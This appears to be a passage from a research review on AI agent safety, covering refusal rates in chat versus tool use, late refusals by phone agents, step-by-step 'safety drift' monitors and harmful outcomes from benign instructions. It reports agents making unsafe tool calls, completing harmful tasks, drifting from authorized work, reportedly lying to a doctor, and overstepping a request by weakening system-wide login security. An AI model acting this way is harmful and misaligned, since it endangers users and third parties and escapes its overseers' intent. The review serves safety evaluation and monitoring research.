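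*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) makes a much larger comparison, using 384 harmful requests written in matched versions, one for plain chat and others for an agent with tools, such as a function that makes wire transfers. Fixed rules decided whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it lacked a required approval. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 9.8% (Command R 7B) and 51.9% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe call in the ordinary tool version. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe, so its low figure isn't evidence that it chose its actions carefully.

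Gupta and colleagues also measured how far the hidden state lay along the refusal direction just before the model chose between replying and calling a tool. Lower values predicted unsafe calls with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86 across five models. Restoring the value from the chat version prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then called no tool. An early hidden state can therefore predict an agent's action and partly control it. But the experiment covers only single calls, and the tool versions differed in wording from the chat versions because they named specific tools.

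### The first exchange and the complete run

Giving a model tools may be enough to make it refuse less often. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the requests in plain conversation, 55.1% when it was given a list of tools but told to answer in writing, and 9.6% when it was told to use the tools. The hidden states still clearly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so the models seem to need stronger signs of harm before they refuse to use a tool.

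The researchers then compared refusals in a single exchange with the endings of complete runs. The two refusal rates differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points, though neither was consistently higher, and the outcome was the same in both tests for 88.5% of the requests. The main exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 7.5% of requests in the single exchange but ended 31.6% of its complete runs in refusal.

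For most of these models, a single exchange gives a reasonable estimate of how often an agent will refuse. This doesn't show that the first response in a particular run predicts how that run ends, because the two figures come from separate runs with different prompts and tools. As with task failure, much of the agreement could arise because some requests are more obviously harmful than others.

### Agents that begin a harmful task and stop

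An agent can also start a harmful task and refuse partway through. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate phone apps by tapping and typing. They measured refusals in three ways. In the first, the agent saw the phone's home screen and chose one action. In the second, the researchers showed it screenshots from a recorded run, step by step, and stopped at the first action that didn't match the recording. In the third, it worked on a real phone for up to 30 steps while a person reviewed each action and blocked the final harmful ones.

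| Model | Refused at first step (1,381 tasks) | Refused during recorded run (144 tasks) | Refused during real run (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-medium | 37.9% | 38.2% | 76.0% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 7.5% | 8.3% | 20.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 4.4% | 4.9% | 14.0% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If the task sets are comparable, testing only the first action would miss about half of GPT-5.4's refusals. The researchers chose the 50 tasks at random from the 144, so chance is unlikely to explain why GPT-5.4's refusal rate doubled. The smaller increases are less certain, since Gemini's 14% represents only seven of the 50 tasks.

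The recorded runs seem to contradict this, because their rates were nearly the same as at the first step even though the agent could refuse at any point. But more than half of GPT-5.4's recorded runs ended in some other failure, such as an action that didn't match the recording. Many of them may have stopped before the agent would have refused.

Recovery was uncommon in some agents. AutoGLM-Phone never refused and completed 96% of the harmful tasks on the real phone. Another open model, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, recognized 68.8% of the harmful instructions when asked to judge them, but refused none of them when acting as an agent.

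A late refusal is also less useful from an agent than from a chatbot, because the agent may already have sent a message or paid for an order, while a chatbot that stops after half a sentence has usually revealed nothing. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) warns about this and reports that a small share of refusals on AgentHarm came after the agent had started work. Late refusals may have been rarer there than on the phones because the study's task versions included step-by-step instructions, which make the harm easier to see at the start.

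In their main experiment, refusal also depended on how much text was in the agent's context. With 200,000 tokens of random text after the task description, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. Both models also became much worse at harmless tasks, so some of the extra refusals may have been due to confusion. An agent's context grows as it works, so a refusal rate measured on short prompts may not apply late in a long task. But the researchers added all the text before the agent started, so they didn't observe this change within a single run.

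### Steps that look safe and add up to a leak

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads some emails, saves the data to a file and sends a message through an external email service. Each step is a normal part of the job, but the message contains raw customer data. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, use this example to define "safety drift" as a series of steps that each look safe but together cause a violation. (Yu and colleagues use the same term for agents that refuse and then act.)

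Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor estimates the risk of a violation from the steps so far:

1. After each step, it records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two values can only stay the same or rise.
2. Twelve rules convert this record into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Reading sensitive data and then making an irreversible network request counts as a violation.
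3. From past runs, the researchers estimate the probability of moving from each level to every other level in one step. These probabilities form a matrix $\mathbf{P}$, with a separate matrix for each type of task.
4. The probability of a violation within $h$ steps from level $i$ is then $[\mathbf{P}^h]_{i,\text{violated}}$. The monitor intervenes when this exceeds a threshold.

Across all task types, an agent at the mild level had a 13% chance of a violation on the next step and a 46.3% chance within five steps.

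The data came from 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office tasks, with an average of 8.3 steps. The researchers set aside 72 runs for testing, 38 of which contained a violation:

| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Judge model, one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Judge model with the last three steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
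| Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% |

Their monitor gave its warning an average of 3.7 steps before the violation.

This comparison probably reflects the type of task more than the agent's steps. The monitor knows the type of task, and violations occurred in all 100 research and communication runs, 80 of 100 data-handling runs, 4 of 90 system administration runs and 2 of 67 debugging runs. A rule that flagged every run of the first two types, without using the steps, would detect 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). The monitor's results are almost the same. However, the monitor waits until the agent has reached a risky level, which disrupts less work than blocking the task at the start.

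The labels also inflate the number of violations. They depend mostly on which tools the agent used and which files it read, so an agent that removed all personal details before sending an email could still count as having leaked data.

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides better evidence for looking at the whole sequence. It studies runs in which an agent used only legitimate tools but moved away from the task its user had authorized. Nine measures of individual steps, each computed with three models, distinguished these runs from normal ones with an AUROC of at most 0.73. The uncertainty of the models' token predictions was close to chance, at 0.47 to 0.56. When a model instead scored how well each run matched the authorized role, goal and evidence, the AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99.

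Those scores are from tests in which the model saw the complete run. He and colleagues also built a monitor that sees only the steps so far. Using either of the two larger models they tried, it detected drift with an F1 score above 93% on three other sets of tasks. It did worse when each step fitted the task but the agent left required work unfinished or relied on weak evidence.

### What a small risk per step adds up to

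Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of departing from its task at each step, and that the steps are independent. The chance of at least one departure in 50 steps is

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx0.64$$

An agent that looks safe at any single step would still depart from its task in about 18% of ten-step runs and almost two-thirds of long runs.

Real steps aren't independent, because they share the same task, the same model and a growing context. If departures cluster in certain runs, the chance of at least one departure over 50 steps is lower than 64%. For example, half the runs might have a 4% risk at each step and the other half no risk. The average risk per step is still 2%, but the chance of a departure over 50 steps is 87% in the risky half and 43.5% overall. In the most extreme case, 2% of runs go wrong at every step and the rest never do, so the overall chance is 2%. The violation rates by task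 type in Dhodapkar and Pishori's data suggest strong clustering.

If the tester measured the 2% risk per step near the start of a run and the risk later grows, a departure is more likely than a constant 2% would imply. In the same data, agents at the safe level never moved straight to a violation, while those at the mild level did so 13% of the time. If an agent's risk per step is 2% for the first 25 steps and 4% for the next 25, the chance of at least one departure is 78%.

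Ruan and colleagues describe a similar problem with safeguards that repeatedly decide whether to stop an agent. If each of two checks lets 98% of successful runs continue, the pair lets through 98% when both stop the same runs, but only 96% when they stop different ones. It is impossible to tell from the individual rates how much the stopped runs overlap, so they measured the rate for the complete sequence. A tester who has complete runs can measure departures the same way, by counting how many runs went wrong, without assuming independence.

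Dhodapkar and Pishori point out that their model implies every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs forever without supervision. This follows from how they set up the levels. The 2% calculation implies the same, because $0.98^n$ approaches zero as $n$ grows. Real tasks end, so the risk over a task's expected length matters more. A departure also doesn't always end in harm, since the agent may notice it and recover.

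### Harm that builds up across an agent's components

Some agents divide a task among several components, each of which sees only part of it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, studied WebThinker, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. The same language model acts as planner, web explorer, research assistant and writer. When the researchers put harmful questions directly to the model QwQ-32B, 7% of its responses contained no refusal phrase, compared with 49% when it ran inside the agent. The share of responses that a judge model classified as non-refusals rose similarly, from 0% to 42%.

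To find out why, Chen and colleagues gave the model one role at a time. When they told the model its role, such as planner, and then asked the harmful question, the share of responses without a refusal phrase rose from 9.9% to between 13% and 22%, depending on the role. When they gave it the work of that role, the share rose to between 51% and 76%. They conclude that a professional role suppresses refusal. The work itself may also matter, since a request to edit a paragraph or search for a term can look harmless without the original question.

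They also used two probes to track the hidden states through the stages of the research, one trained to detect harm and the other to detect refusal. The harm probe's readings were neutral for the web explorer's material and borderline for the research assistant. At the writer stage, the harm probe consistently indicated harm, but the refusal probe still indicated compliance. The writer's hidden states therefore seemed to encode that the report was harmful, yet the writer didn't refuse to write it.

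The researchers trained both probes outside the agent, where they were about 90% accurate, and the readings may be less reliable for an agent's long and unusual prompts. They also didn't alter the hidden states at these stages to see whether the writer would then refuse. Still, the result suggests a practical limit on first-token tests of such systems, because the planner produces its first token before the agent has collected any of the material that makes the report dangerous.

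### Harm from ordinary instructions

Some harms arise from harmless requests, which an agent would be wrong to refuse at the start. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, looked for such cases in agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, the user wanted a remote-login account with limited privileges. The agent changed the login settings for the whole system instead of just that account, which made every account easier to attack.

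The researchers used an automated search to find these failures. A language model slightly reworded a harmless task, the agent carried it out, and another model checked the run for harm. If that model found no harm, the search tried a new wording, up to ten times. Other models checked that the instruction remained realistic and harmless. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, the search found a harmful run for 72.5% of its starting points in tasks involving the operating system and 60.8% in tasks involving several applications. The same agent had caused no harm in five runs of each original task.

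These percentages show how often a determined search finds harm, not how often users would encounter it. Human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of a sample of the harmful runs. The failures weren't specific to one agent. When the researchers gave 117 confirmed instructions to seven other agents, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions led to harm in at least one of three runs.

In the remote-login case, agreeing to help was the right first response. The harm came later, when the agent chose which settings to change, so a monitor would have to compare those changes with the user's request.
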